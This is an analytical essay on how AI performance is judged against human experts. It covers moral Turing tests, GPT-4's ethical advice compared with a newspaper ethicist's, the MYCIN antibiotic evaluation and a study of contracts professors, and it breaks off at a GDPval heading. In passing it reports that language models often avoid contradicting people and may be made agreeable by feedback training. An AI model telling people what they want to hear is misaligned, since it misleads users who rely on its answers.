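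This example does not address Volokh's definition, which requires only that readers agree with the proposed opinion, not that their beliefs change. By that standard, the brilliant opinion failed and the one-line opinion succeeded. But if agreement is all that counts, a program can do well by guessing what the panel already believes. Hasday's second criticism, that Americans often dispute who the real experts are, makes this problem more serious, because the choice of panel could decide the result.

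Hasday looks instead for measures that do not depend on how well an opinion reads, such as what happens after the decision. In bail hearings, where a court judge decides whether to release someone before trial, researchers can count how many released defendants miss their court dates or get arrested again. A 2018 analysis by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Hasday cites, estimated that an algorithm that jailed the same share of defendants as New York's court judges could reduce crime by between 14.4% and 24.7%. Critics dispute the measures themselves. A defendant may miss a court date because of a sick child rather than an attempt to flee, and arrests depend on where the police patrol. Even measures this imperfect are rare in other areas of law. Sentencing has several competing aims. Lawyers largely agree that contract law should carry out what the parties intended, but Hasday sees no way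 to measure how often court judges achieve this.

Hasday proposes counting how often higher courts agree with a decision. Courts would assign cases at random to human and AI judges at the same level, and researchers would compare how often higher courts reversed each group. They could also compare how often losing parties appealed. Hasday would exclude cases in which the higher court overrules its own precedent, and cases that depend on watching a witness testify, since the higher court sees only the written record.

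He illustrates this with the US Board of Immigration Appeals, whose 23 members review immigration judges' decisions. About a quarter of the Board's decisions go on to a federal appeals court. Those cases are unlikely to be typical, so he suggests promoting some members to a new court that would review a random sample of decisions by the Board's human and AI members. A random sample also matters because higher courts choose to review so few cases. The US Supreme Court reviews about 0.1% of federal appeals court decisions.

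This measure has two advantages over Volokh's panel. The law already gives higher courts the authority to say who was right, so nobody has to agree on a list of experts, and the measure scores the result rather than the prose. But it cannot detect an error that the higher court shares, and a machine could score well by predicting what its superiors will do, which is the kind of decision Afrouzi objects to. The reviewing court would also have to be blind to who made each decision. Afrouzi warns that human judges may defer to an AI's decision more, or less, than to a colleague's, depending on their attitude to technology.

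Hasday's other route relies on the Condorcet jury theorem instead of a test. According to the theorem, if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and they reach their views independently, a majority vote is more accurate than a single member. If each court judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time and a majority of eleven about 92%. An AI that reproduced the majority view of all qualified court judges would be more accurate than a typical court judge. The calculation assumes that a right answer exists and that court judges make their mistakes independently. The second assumption is doubtful because court judges have similar training and read the same precedents.

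### The five tests compared

Judges look for the better performance only in the comparative moral Turing test and Volokh's test. In the other three, they try to identify the machine or the outsider.

| Test | Who answers | Who judges | What the judge decides | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game (1950) | A machine and an ordinary person | An average person | Which player is the machine | No fixed rule; Turing forecast that judges would be right at most 70% of the time after five minutes |
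| Comparative moral Turing test (2000) | A machine and a person, through descriptions of what they did | A person who does not know who acted | Which agent is less moral | Judges do not pick the machine significantly more often than the person |
| Feigenbaum's test (2003) | A machine and an elite practitioner in each of three fields | Another elite member of the same field | Which player is the colleague | The judge in at least one field cannot reliably tell |
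| Collins and Evans's imitation game | A member of a group and an outsider posing as one | Members of the group | Which player is the real member | No fixed rule; an identification ratio near zero is evidence of interactional expertise |
| Volokh's modified John Henry test (2019) | A program and about ten average performers, on about ten tasks | A panel of about ten experts | How good each piece of work is or, for legal writing, whether it persuades | The program does at least as well as the average performer |

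## Members of the public judging moral advice

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran what they believed was the first systematic comparative moral Turing test, more than twenty years after Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed such a test. The judges were ordinary American adults, and most later experiments on moral advice have also used members of the public. They tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which newer models have since replaced.

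### GPT-4 against philosophy undergraduates

The experiment used ten short descriptions of people breaking a rule. Five of the acts were moral wrongs, such as holding a passer-by at gunpoint, and five broke only a social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Sixty-eight undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course explained in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong. Two raters scored the students' answers, partly by how much they agreed with each answer, and the researchers kept the best one for each act. They gave GPT-4 the same questions with a limit of 600 characters and used its first answer to each, so the selection favoured the humans.

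Of the 299 people who completed the survey, 286 passed the attention and comprehension checks. They resembled the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each judge read all ten pairs and answered ten questions about each pair, such as which author was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more. They could pick either answer or "no preference".

On average, judges picked GPT-4 as the more intelligent author in three more pairs than they picked the student. Its lead was about two pairs for rationality and for agreement, one and a half for trustworthiness, and just over one for virtue, fairness and being a better person. The differences in compassion, emotion and bias were not significant. If each "no preference" counts as half a win, these leads amount to win rates of about 65% for intelligence, 60% for agreement and 56% for virtue. Aharoni and colleagues report a large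 effect, but their statistic mostly reflects how consistently judges favoured GPT-4 rather than by how much. Ten acts are also too few to show how GPT-4 would do on other acts.

GPT-4 comfortably passed the comparative test. But Aharoni and colleagues had judges compare explanations instead of actions, so the test may have favoured whoever explains best, a worry that Allen, Varner and Zinser raised.

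The judges then learned that a chatbot had written one answer in every pair, and they went through the pairs again to identify it. They were right about 71% of the time, and 80% of them identified the machine in more than half the pairs. GPT-4 therefore failed the identification test, although the researchers had predicted that judges would do no better than chance. The researchers suggest that judges may have recognized GPT-4's answers because they were better. About 70% of judges said the answers differed in word choice, and the same share mentioned length, but they gave these explanations only after learning about the chatbot.

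Asking about quality first kept suspicion of AI out of the ratings. Between the two tasks, the researchers asked judges who they thought had written the answers, and only seven said a machine. That count may be low, because the list offered three groups of students and "some other source" but did not mention computers. By the time judges tried to identify the machine's answers, they had already decided which answer in each pair was better, so they might have scored differently at identifying them on a first reading.

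*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) did not make this separation. Its 153 judges read answers to dilemmas from 30 people and from two models in OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 family. In the same task, the judges guessed who had written each answer, with a small bonus for a correct guess, and said whether they agreed with it. They agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, regardless of who had written them. This could be prejudice against machines, but judges may also have guessed "machine" because they disliked an answer. Because both questions were in one task, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

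When Garcia and colleagues sorted the answers by their true source, judges agreed more with humans about choices with no moral stakes, and more with the newer model about dilemmas that involve doing harm directly, such as pushing a person off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. But that model endorsed such acts less often than people did, so the judges may have preferred its verdicts rather than its reasoning.

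### Whether judges rewarded style

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to the GPT-4 experiment, attributes the judges' preference to the style of the machine's language. Both papers appeared in *Scientific Reports*.

The pair about the gunpoint robbery shows why style and substance are hard to separate. The student argues that the man harmed an innocent person, meant to do wrong from the start, and robbed someone hard-working to feed an addiction. GPT-4's answer also condemns the harm and the motive, and adds that the victim has a right to safety and personal autonomy. A judge might count this as a further reason, or might just find the wording more educated.

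Some of the original results fit the style explanation. GPT-4 had its biggest leads on intelligence and rationality, and none on compassion. Its answers were also longer, averaging 405 characters against the students' 324. Aharoni and colleagues did not match the lengths more closely because they wanted to test the kind of answer people normally get. They did remove phrases such as "In my opinion", which opened almost all of GPT-4's answers, and corrected the grammar on both sides. They acknowledged that readers may infer quality partly from word choice. A cleaner test would be to rewrite the students' answers in GPT-4's style, keeping their reasons, and see whether GPT-4's lead disappeared.

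*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* gives another reason to distrust style. Machine judges sorted thirteen models' answers to six classic moral dilemmas, more than 600 in all, into the stages of moral development that psychologists use for people. Most people reason at the fourth stage, but the models' answers overwhelmingly fell into the fifth and sixth, the highest, regardless of model size. If small models can write this way too, sounding morally mature is weak evidence of careful judgement.

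### Language models against a newspaper ethicist

Dillion and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, the second with a much stronger human baseline. In the first, 501 US adults rated moral explanations written by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other participants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They rated the model's explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful.

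The second experiment used 50 dilemmas and answers from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* advice column by Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University. Nine hundred people rated his advice and advice from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. The ratings did not differ significantly on nuance, the only other scale.

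GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its lead. Judges in both experiments often recognised the machine's text, so these models, like GPT-4, passed the comparative test but not the identification test. Some of the columns may also have been in GPT-4o's training data, because they were published before its cutoff date.

Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, had avoided that problem by using 20 columns that appeared after OpenAI had finished the version of GPT-4 they tested. They also tried to remove differences in style by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing, telling it to answer in the same manner, and adjusting their instructions until the length and paragraphs matched. Its answers averaged 323 words and his averaged 343.

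The judges were 100 people recruited online, MBA students, and a panel of academics and clergy. Some judges saw one answer at a time and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers and had to choose the more useful one. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch later published these results with a more careful analysis in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026). The last column of the table shows their intervals, converted from odds to win rates. These intervals account for the same judges and dilemmas appearing more than once in the data.

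| Judges | Mean rating, Appiah | Mean rating, GPT-4 | Choices for GPT-4 | GPT-4's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 | 60% | 53–67% |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 | 51% | 43–60% |
| Academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 | 55% | 34–75% |

The ratings are almost identical in every group, yet online participants preferred GPT-4 when they had to choose. Perhaps people notice small differences more easily when they see both answers together. The result also bears on the argument about style, because GPT-4 kept a lead among lay judges even after the researchers matched length and format. But the human baseline also changed, so comparing this lead with the one over the undergraduates cannot show how much style contributed.

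The panel of academics and clergy comes closest to a test with trained ethicists as judges. Terwiesch and Meincke recruited thirteen academics, four pastors and a rabbi, mainly through their own contacts, and chose mostly academics from outside the United States to avoid regular readers of the column. In Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Meincke called the panel "probably the gold standard" of people who think about ethical problems. Only eleven of them made side-by-side choices, so the interval is wide. Such experts might prefer Appiah two times out of three, or GPT-4 three times out of four. The panel therefore did not show that Appiah was better or that the two were equally good.

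Meincke and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with the same 20 dilemmas and new online participants. The 212 who did not know the source chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time. A rough calculation from the variation between dilemmas and between judges gives an interval of about 46% to 61%, which includes a draw. The lay preference for GPT-4 over Appiah therefore looks smaller and less certain than the earlier 60% suggested. (Among people who saw true labels, its share fell to 46.8%.)

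The AI's advice did better on some subjects than on others. In four dilemmas, people who had read the labelled answers favoured the AI less often than people who had seen no advice and had only said whether they would rather consult a human expert or an AI. One of these dilemmas was about leaving belongings on a beach to claim a spot, and another was about paying to enter a Confederate historical site. Meincke and colleagues observed that these questions were less emotional than the others, and that Appiah told the reader clearly what to do while GPT-4 stayed more abstract.

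The machine's advantage over ordinary people has held up better. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, compared six language models with 22 people recruited online on the same 12 moral vignettes. The models generally did better. But vignettes like these usually contain a ready-made selection of the morally relevant facts, so the adviser does not have to identify them. People who ask for advice often do not know which facts matter.

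Much of the recent evidence concerns old systems. Meincke and colleagues and Garcia and colleagues published in 2026 but used models from 2022 and 2023. Their results are better evidence of how people judge moral advice than of the advice current systems give. Newer models may well do better, but a comparison with GPT-4 can't show that.

### What a lay preference can show

Lay judges are the right people to ask how the public will receive advice. If they find a machine's answer useful and trustworthy without knowing its source, other readers probably will too. This matters because people act on advice they accept. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but that advice from language models persuaded them just as much in everyday dilemmas.

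People's acceptance of advice doesn't show that the reasons for it were good. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), researchers showed people advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice influenced people's judgements whether or not it came with an argument.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to using such ratings as evidence of moral skill. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he argued that a quick reader might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about at length. He saw no reason to trust the average crowd worker's judgement over Appiah's. The timings support part of his complaint. Online participants who compared answers took a median of 29 minutes for about ten dilemmas, or roughly three minutes each. It takes about that long to read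 a letter and two answers of more than 300 words, which leaves little time to think. The academics and clergy took about four minutes per dilemma. They didn't favour Appiah either, which gives Marcus little support, but there were too few of them to settle the question.

Terwiesch and Meincke point out that averaging the judges' ratings penalises controversial advice. An answer that half the readers rate 7 and half rate 1 averages 4, so it loses to a bland answer that everyone rates 5. Yet the controversial answer may make somebody see their situation differently. They also suspect that training on human feedback makes language models more agreeable, which would help the models in this kind of test.

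A judge who reads one answer per dilemma also cannot check whether the adviser is consistent. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which language models tended to favour inaction and to answer "no", even when the question was reworded in a way that left the situation logically identical. Suppose one employee asks whether to report a colleague and gets a persuasive "no", while another in the same position asks whether to keep quiet and also gets a persuasive "no". Both answers might win their comparisons even though they contradict each other. Researchers could catch this by asking each question both ways and showing judges both replies.

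A model does not need to predict readers' moral judgments accurately to win them over. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o and an older model predicted how people would rate 60 situations. The predictions broadly rose and fell with the average ratings of 940 people, but were clearly off in 52 cases.

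Specialists could set the standard instead. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people with degrees or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote criteria for scoring models' answers to dilemmas. This adds expertise that most lay judges lack. But it doesn't compare the models' answers with human ones, and it has the usual weakness of a rubric.

### How far the human baselines reach

The undergraduates wrote a few sentences about acts that were mostly easy to classify. Judges preferred GPT-4's short explanations to good ones by students, but this is little evidence about difficult cases, where an adviser has to decide which of several conflicting obligations should take priority.

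Appiah is a far stronger opponent, but he is one person writing in one format. His column has to interest thousands of readers besides the one who wrote in, and he cannot ask that person questions. Terwiesch and Meincke limit their conclusion to 20 pieces of newspaper advice and say they did not assess Appiah's ability as an adviser. GPT-4 also had a sample of his prose to imitate, and its training data probably included earlier columns, so some of its success may have come from his own writing.

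A weaker baseline may be more informative for people who would otherwise ask strangers online. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compares language models' advice on everyday well-being with advice from Reddit, using teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and human resources staff as blind judges. These judges have experience giving advice, but not necessarily training in ethics.

Terwiesch and Meincke would have liked the original letter-writers to judge the answers, but the column's letters are anonymous, so their judges had to imagine facing the problem themselves. One letter came from a man who had hidden a trust fund from his spouse for fifteen years. GPT-4's answer encourages him to be honest and to trust his partner's love. A judge might find that reassuring, but the answer contains almost nothing about how to break the news or what to do if his spouse is furious.

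## Experts judging short answers from their own profession

Only eleven academics and clergy chose between Appiah's advice and GPT-4's, too few to show what specialists think of a machine's work in their own field. Two studies, nearly half a century apart, give better evidence. In the first, infectious-disease doctors rated prescriptions by a program called MYCIN. In the second, contracts professors compared answers to students' questions.

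### MYCIN and the meningitis specialists

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, using rules based on specialists' experience. Their first evaluation, on blood infections, was hard to interpret because the experts were not blinded and disagreed about the best treatments. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a blind evaluation on meningitis, in which the task was to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism responsible. It is an edited version of a 1979 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

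A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The people could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

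The judges were eight specialists from other institutions who had all published on meningitis. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a program. For each case they first wrote their own recommendation, then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
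|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment the patient received | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (average 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it received only two more acceptable ratings than the best specialist. Even if all 80 of its ratings were independent, the confidence interval around its 65% score would run from about 54% to 75%, and it should be wider because the ratings cover only ten cases. There is much stronger evidence that MYCIN's prescriptions were more acceptable than the student's.

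Including people of several ranks was a good idea, because it tested the judges as well as the program. The judges rated the student lowest and the resident well below the average specialist. If they had been unable to tell a student's prescriptions from a specialist's, their approval of MYCIN would have meant little.

The judges also rejected nearly half of the specialists' prescriptions. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges chose penicillin alone. The other four judges wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. A prescriber's score therefore depended partly on whether the judges favored the same approach.

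The laboratory eventually identified the organisms, which supplied part of an answer key. By that measure, the doctors who treated the patients did as well as MYCIN. But they often did so by giving several broad-spectrum drugs, and in six cases one drug or none would have been enough. Scoring by the key alone would have rewarded overprescribing, which is one reason Yu and colleagues needed judges. The researchers suggested using the same method wherever experts accept several approaches.

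MYCIN never entered routine use. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, its developers explain that they expected doctors to reject it for mundane reasons. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. A consultation could take half an hour or more. Most doctors also seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. The developers stopped active work on MYCIN in late 1978, before the journal published the evaluation, and within five years new antibiotics had made its knowledge badly out of date.

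The blind evaluation measured the quality of MYCIN's advice, but a doctor deciding whether to use the program also had to consider how much trouble it was to get that advice. Its developers applied this lesson to ONCOCIN, a program for planning chemotherapy, which doctors at a Stanford clinic began using on a limited basis in 1981. Using it took five to seven minutes and replaced a form they would otherwise have filled in by hand.

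### Sixteen contracts professors and two machines

Salinas and colleagues gave the human experts only about three minutes per answer, much less than MYCIN's rivals had. Their sixteen professors, from fourteen US law schools, each answered ten questions that other participants had written. The same professors then made 2,918 forced choices, each time picking the answer they would rather give to a student.

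The participants appear to be the paper's sixteen co-authors from law schools other than Stanford. That group includes Ian Ayres, Gregory Klass and Rebecca Stone, who wrote the casebook (a textbook built around court decisions) that all the participants teach from. If the participants were these co-authors, the human baseline included these three, and the judges had more of a stake in the study than ordinary volunteers. It is not obvious whether that stake would have favored the AI or the human answers.

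The AI systems, both from Google, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, and NotebookLM, which ran largely on the same model but could look things up in the casebook. The researchers chose Google because it had made a documented effort to adapt its models for education. Both were leading systems when the professors judged them in August 2025.

The forty questions fell into four types of ten questions each:

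- Case or code questions ask what a particular case or statute says, such as the facts of *Ever-Tite Roofing Corp. v. Green*.
- Doctrine questions ask for an explanation of a legal concept, such as when an offer is irrevocable.
- Hypotheticals apply the law to invented facts. In one, somebody promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz and shouts "I revoke!" when the swimmers are halfway there.
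- Policy questions ask for the reasons behind a rule, such as why a person who makes an offer cannot declare that silence will count as acceptance.

The study's stated purpose was to test judgement where no answer key exists, but many of its questions have a fairly definite answer. The professors who submitted the forty questions labelled 24 of them as having one clear answer or a narrow set of compatible ones. Those 24 included eight of the ten hypotheticals, a type of question that Salinas and colleagues treat as a model case of legal judgement, but only one policy question. The policy questions are therefore the best test of the study's central claim.

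### How often the machines won

Gemini won 75.92% of its comparisons with professors and NotebookLM won 74.75%. All sixteen judges preferred the AI answers overall, choosing them at a median rate of about 76% and a minimum of 56%, so the result did not depend on a few enthusiasts.

The machines' lead barely varied by question type. Gemini's win rate ranged from 74.24% on hypotheticals to 77.17% on case or code questions, and NotebookLM's from 72.69% to 76.80% on the same two types. The machines' lead did not shrink on policy questions, as it should have if they had been winning mainly by recalling facts. The professors marked 14 of their 153 answers as outside their course or as needing research, and leaving those out hardly changed the results, so unfamiliar topics do not explain why the professors lost.

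One professor stood out, narrowly beating Gemini and tying with NotebookLM. The Bradley-Terry model nevertheless ranks Gemini first, this professor second and NotebookLM third, because it also uses comparisons between Gemini and NotebookLM. Gemini won about 60% of those, which raises its estimated strength and lowers NotebookLM's. The difference between Gemini and the professor was not statistically significant.

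The two machines' results do not fit a single scale very well. Their win rates against professors correspond to odds of about 3.15 to 1 for Gemini and 2.96 to 1 for NotebookLM. The ratio of those odds implies that Gemini should beat NotebookLM about 52% of the time, but it won 60%. Some of the gap may be chance, or the judges may have cared about a difference between the machines that hardly mattered when either was compared with a professor.

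Access to the casebook did not help NotebookLM. Even on questions answerable from the casebook, NotebookLM won only 42% of its comparisons with Gemini. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini could already handle first-year contract law without the casebook, or that long passages of text made it harder for NotebookLM to use the relevant part. The researchers also instructed NotebookLM, but not Gemini, to avoid citing cases from outside the casebook.

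The blinding may have been weaker than it looks. The website grouped pairs by question, so judges could see the same answer several times in a row. The researchers never paired two professors' answers, so every pair contained at least one machine answer. An attentive judge could have noticed that some answers kept coming back and guessed that a machine had written them. However, the professors did not know that every pair included a machine answer, and their instructions suggested that some pairs might not.

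### Harmful answers

For each answer, the researchers calculated the share of judges who flagged it as harmful to a student's learning, then averaged those shares for each author. The average was 3.41% for Gemini, 3.64% for NotebookLM, 3.53% for the two combined, and 12.06% for the professors. The intervals for machines and professors do not overlap.

The share of answers that judges flagged as harmful ranged from 1.00% to 39.75% across individual professors, so at least one professor had a lower rate than either machine. A law school that wants to avoid bad answers could get a similar improvement by choosing which professors answer questions.

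The flag did not distinguish false answers from merely useless ones. Its label on the website began with the words "Low Quality", so a judge might reasonably have used it for a hurried two-line reply that contained no mistakes. Judges spent only about 45 seconds on each comparison, so they might well have missed a subtle mistake in a confident answer, whether a human or an AI wrote it.

A 3.53% rate still means that judges flagged a machine's answer about once in every 28 assessments. This may be tolerable for a student who can check with a professor later, but a student who relies on the machine for a whole semester would probably get several such answers.

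### Whether length and style explain the preference

The machines' normal range of 50 to 108 words came from the middle half of the professors' sample answers. A quarter of those samples therefore had 50 words or fewer, but the instructions steered the machines away from answers that short. The limits brought the typical lengths closer together but left the machines with a smaller share of very brief answers than the professors had.

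The judges tended to prefer longer answers. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model, to predict which answer would win from differences in seven features that a computer can count without understanding the text. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, on a logarithmic scale, had about 1.9 times the odds of winning. In an otherwise even pair, that would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%.

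Judges tended to reject answers that scored as easier to read on the Flesch scale, which uses the length of words and sentences. They also tended to reject answers with more question marks and more "scaffolding", meaning phrases that guide a student through the reasoning. Educators usually recommend both readable text and this kind of guidance. The other four features, covering legal references, confidence, nuance and structure, had no clear effect.

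The researchers then estimated how often the machines would have won on these features alone. They sorted the comparisons into ten groups by the machine's predicted chance of winning and compared the prediction with the actual result in each. The machines consistently won more often than predicted, and the gap was largest in the group with the lowest predicted chance. Differences in these seven features therefore cannot explain the whole preference for the machines' answers.

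Salinas and colleagues conclude that content probably explains part of the rest. This is plausible, but the regression cannot separate content from unmeasured aspects of style. A machine's sentences may flow better or contain fewer slips than those of a professor typing for three minutes, and none of the seven features would fully capture that. A longer answer also has room for extra content, such as an exception or example, so removing the effect of length may hide some of what made the machines' answers better.

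### Agreement as evidence of a shared standard

The most original idea in the paper by Salinas and colleagues is to use agreement between judges to find out whether the professors were applying a common standard or just shared a liking for the machine. Researchers usually measure agreement to check that their data are reliable.

Suppose two judges each choose the machine's answer over the professor's in 76% of pairs. If they share only a general liking for the machine's prose, the 24% of pairs in which each chooses the professor will overlap by no more than chance. If they share a standard, they will tend to choose the professor in the same pairs, those where the professor's answer was better. They will then agree more often than their general liking for the machine alone would produce.

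The test needs a figure for how often judges would agree without a shared standard. For judges who choose independently, it is the chance agreement that kappa subtracts:

$$0.76^2 + 0.24^2 \approx 0.64$$

Salinas and colleagues use a different figure. For each pair of answers, they take the share $p$ of judges who preferred the machine and compute

$$L = |1 - 2p|$$

This is the lowest possible agreement between two judges who follow their own private leanings, though the paper describes it as the agreement to expect from them. With $p$ at 0.76 it is 0.52, which two judges would reach only if they never both chose the professor. Judges with private tastes would sometimes both choose the professor by chance, so their expected agreement would be higher.

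The comparison has a further problem, because the researchers calculate $p$ separately for each pair. Suppose $K$ judges see a pair and $m$ of them are in the minority. Subtracting $L$ from the observed agreement leaves

$$\frac{2m(m-1)}{K(K-1)}$$

Observed agreement cannot fall below the bound whatever the judges do, and it exceeds the bound by the most when they disagree most. If six judges split three against three, 40% of the pairs of judges agree and the bound is zero, a difference of 40 percentage points. If all six choose the same answer, observed agreement and the bound are both 100%, so there is no difference. The finding that agreement exceeded the bound is therefore almost no evidence that the judges share a standard.

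A fairer comparison is with the agreement expected if judges chose independently, calculated from Gemini's win rates. These range from 74.24% to 77.17% across question types, so expected agreement is between 0.62 and 0.65. The table shows this alongside the agreement that Salinas and colleagues observed in comparisons between Gemini and professors. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

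| Question type | Labelled as having a clear answer (of 10) | Agreement expected from independent choices | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case or code | 9 | 0.65 | 0.68 | about 0.1 |
| Doctrine | 6 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.65 | 0–0.1 |
| Hypotheticals | 8 | 0.62 | 0.65 | about 0.1 |
| Policy | 1 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.77 | 0.35–0.40 |

Only the policy questions show much more agreement than chance. Each figure is an average over ten questions, so if agreement typically varies by ten percentage points from one question to another, each average has a standard error of about three points. On that assumption, agreement on policy questions exceeds chance by about four standard errors, which is strong evidence that the judges were responding to something in common. The excess is about one standard error for case or code questions and for hypotheticals, and it may be zero for doctrine. The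 results for these three types are compatible with a weak shared standard or with none.

This pattern is odd, because professors ought to agree most on questions that have a right answer. Perhaps both answers to a factual question were usually correct, so the judges chose by taste, while on policy questions one answer may more often have missed the point of the rule. If so, the evidence that professors share a standard is strongest on policy questions, where it matters most to the study.

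Other results from the study support the idea better than the bound does. Judges were more likely to choose a professor's answer when other judges also favoured it. Professors' win rates also differed far more than they would have if the judges had chosen independently. If every judge had simply picked the machine three times out of four, nearly all the professors would have won between 13% and 37% of their comparisons, even with only fifty comparisons each. They actually won between about 3% and 51%. The judges agreed that some colleagues wrote better answers than others, although they often disagreed about a single pair.

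Agreement among judges can come from a shared bias as easily as from a shared professional standard. If they all favour longer answers, they will agree that a professor's two-line answer should lose. Measuring agreement on pairs of similar length would help to rule this out. Another check would be to pair two professors' answers, because a preference for AI answers could not affect those choices, but the study has no such pairs. Even if the judges do share a standard, it may not be the right one for a tutor.

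Salinas and colleagues also considered whether the machines' answers were good enough for an average professor but not for a better one. As a rough measure of each judge's ability, they used how often the judge's own written answers won. Stronger writers were no more likely than weaker ones to choose their colleagues' answers. But with sixteen judges, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate tendency.

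### A machine judge for newer models

The professors had time to judge only two AI systems. To rank others, Salinas and colleagues used Llama-4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, as a judge. They told it to act as an experienced contracts professor and to weigh accuracy, clarity and usefulness to a student.

They first checked the machine judge, Llama, against the human judges. For each professor, they removed that professor's votes and found the majority choice among the remaining judges of each pair. They then counted how often the professor and Llama each matched that majority on the same pairs. Llama matched it about as often as the professor who agreed with the majority most, and more often than most professors did.

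This check is easier to pass than it sounds. If three professors each independently choose the machine's answer 76% of the time, their majority will favour it in about 85% of pairs. A judge who always chose the machine's answer would therefore match the majority 85% of the time, while a fourth professor who also independently chose it 76% of the time would match the majority only about 68% of the time. So a machine judge that strongly favours machine prose could look more reliable than the professors without understanding any contract law. The check would be more convincing if it covered only pairs in which most professors preferred the human answer.

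The researchers then had Llama judge 42,652 pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first, followed by ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model ranked above the average professor. Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly better when it could reason before answering. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked last among the models.

Salinas and colleagues say these results illustrate that the gap between the best machines and the professors has widened since August 2025. The evidence for this is weak. Two newer models did rank above Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked below it. All 42,652 pairs came from the same forty questions, an average of more than a thousand per question, so the ranking's confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Above all, no professor judged the newer models' answers. The researchers are more confident in the overall pattern than in the exact order.

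### Who took part and what they left out

The researchers invited all sixty professors who had taught from the casebook in the previous four years, and sixteen accepted. Six of the sixteen (38%) taught at one of the fourteen top-ranked law schools, compared with 22% of all those invited. Nearly all had tenure. These credentials make it harder to dismiss the human baseline as weak, but other contracts teachers might judge the answers differently.

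The comparison also did not test whether either answer was good enough to give a student. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that many earlier evaluations found leading models not yet acceptable for legal analysis or student advice, but note that those studies scored accuracy and did not use models designed to reason before answering. Newer models may account for part of the difference, but both results can also be true, because a model can beat a professor who has three minutes and still not give a student an adequate answer.

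Office hours also involve more than one short reply. A professor can ask what the student has misunderstood, notice that an explanation has not worked, and try another. Two of the forty questions rested on a false premise, so a good answer had to correct the student. Such questions are a useful test because language models often avoid contradicting people, but two are too few to show how well the models handle them.

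No one measured what students learned, either. The professors tended to reject answers that asked questions or guided the student step by step, although a student might learn more from working something out than from reading a polished explanation. Salinas and colleagues recommend randomised trials in real courses to measure learning. Julian Nyarko, who led the research, says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that he and his colleagues are not calling for wholesale adoption of AI tutors, but that blanket scepticism may be just as unwarranted.

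## Experts judging long pieces of professional work

The contracts professors took about three minutes to write each answer and about 45 seconds to make each comparison. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, the human work took almost seven hours on average, and judges needed 109 minutes to compare the results the first time they saw a task. Comparing took roughly a quarter as long as writing in both studies, but much more can go wrong in seven hours of work. An AI may misread one of a dozen source documents, carry a wrong figure through a spreadsheet, or deliver the wrong kind of file.

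### How GDPval chose its tasks

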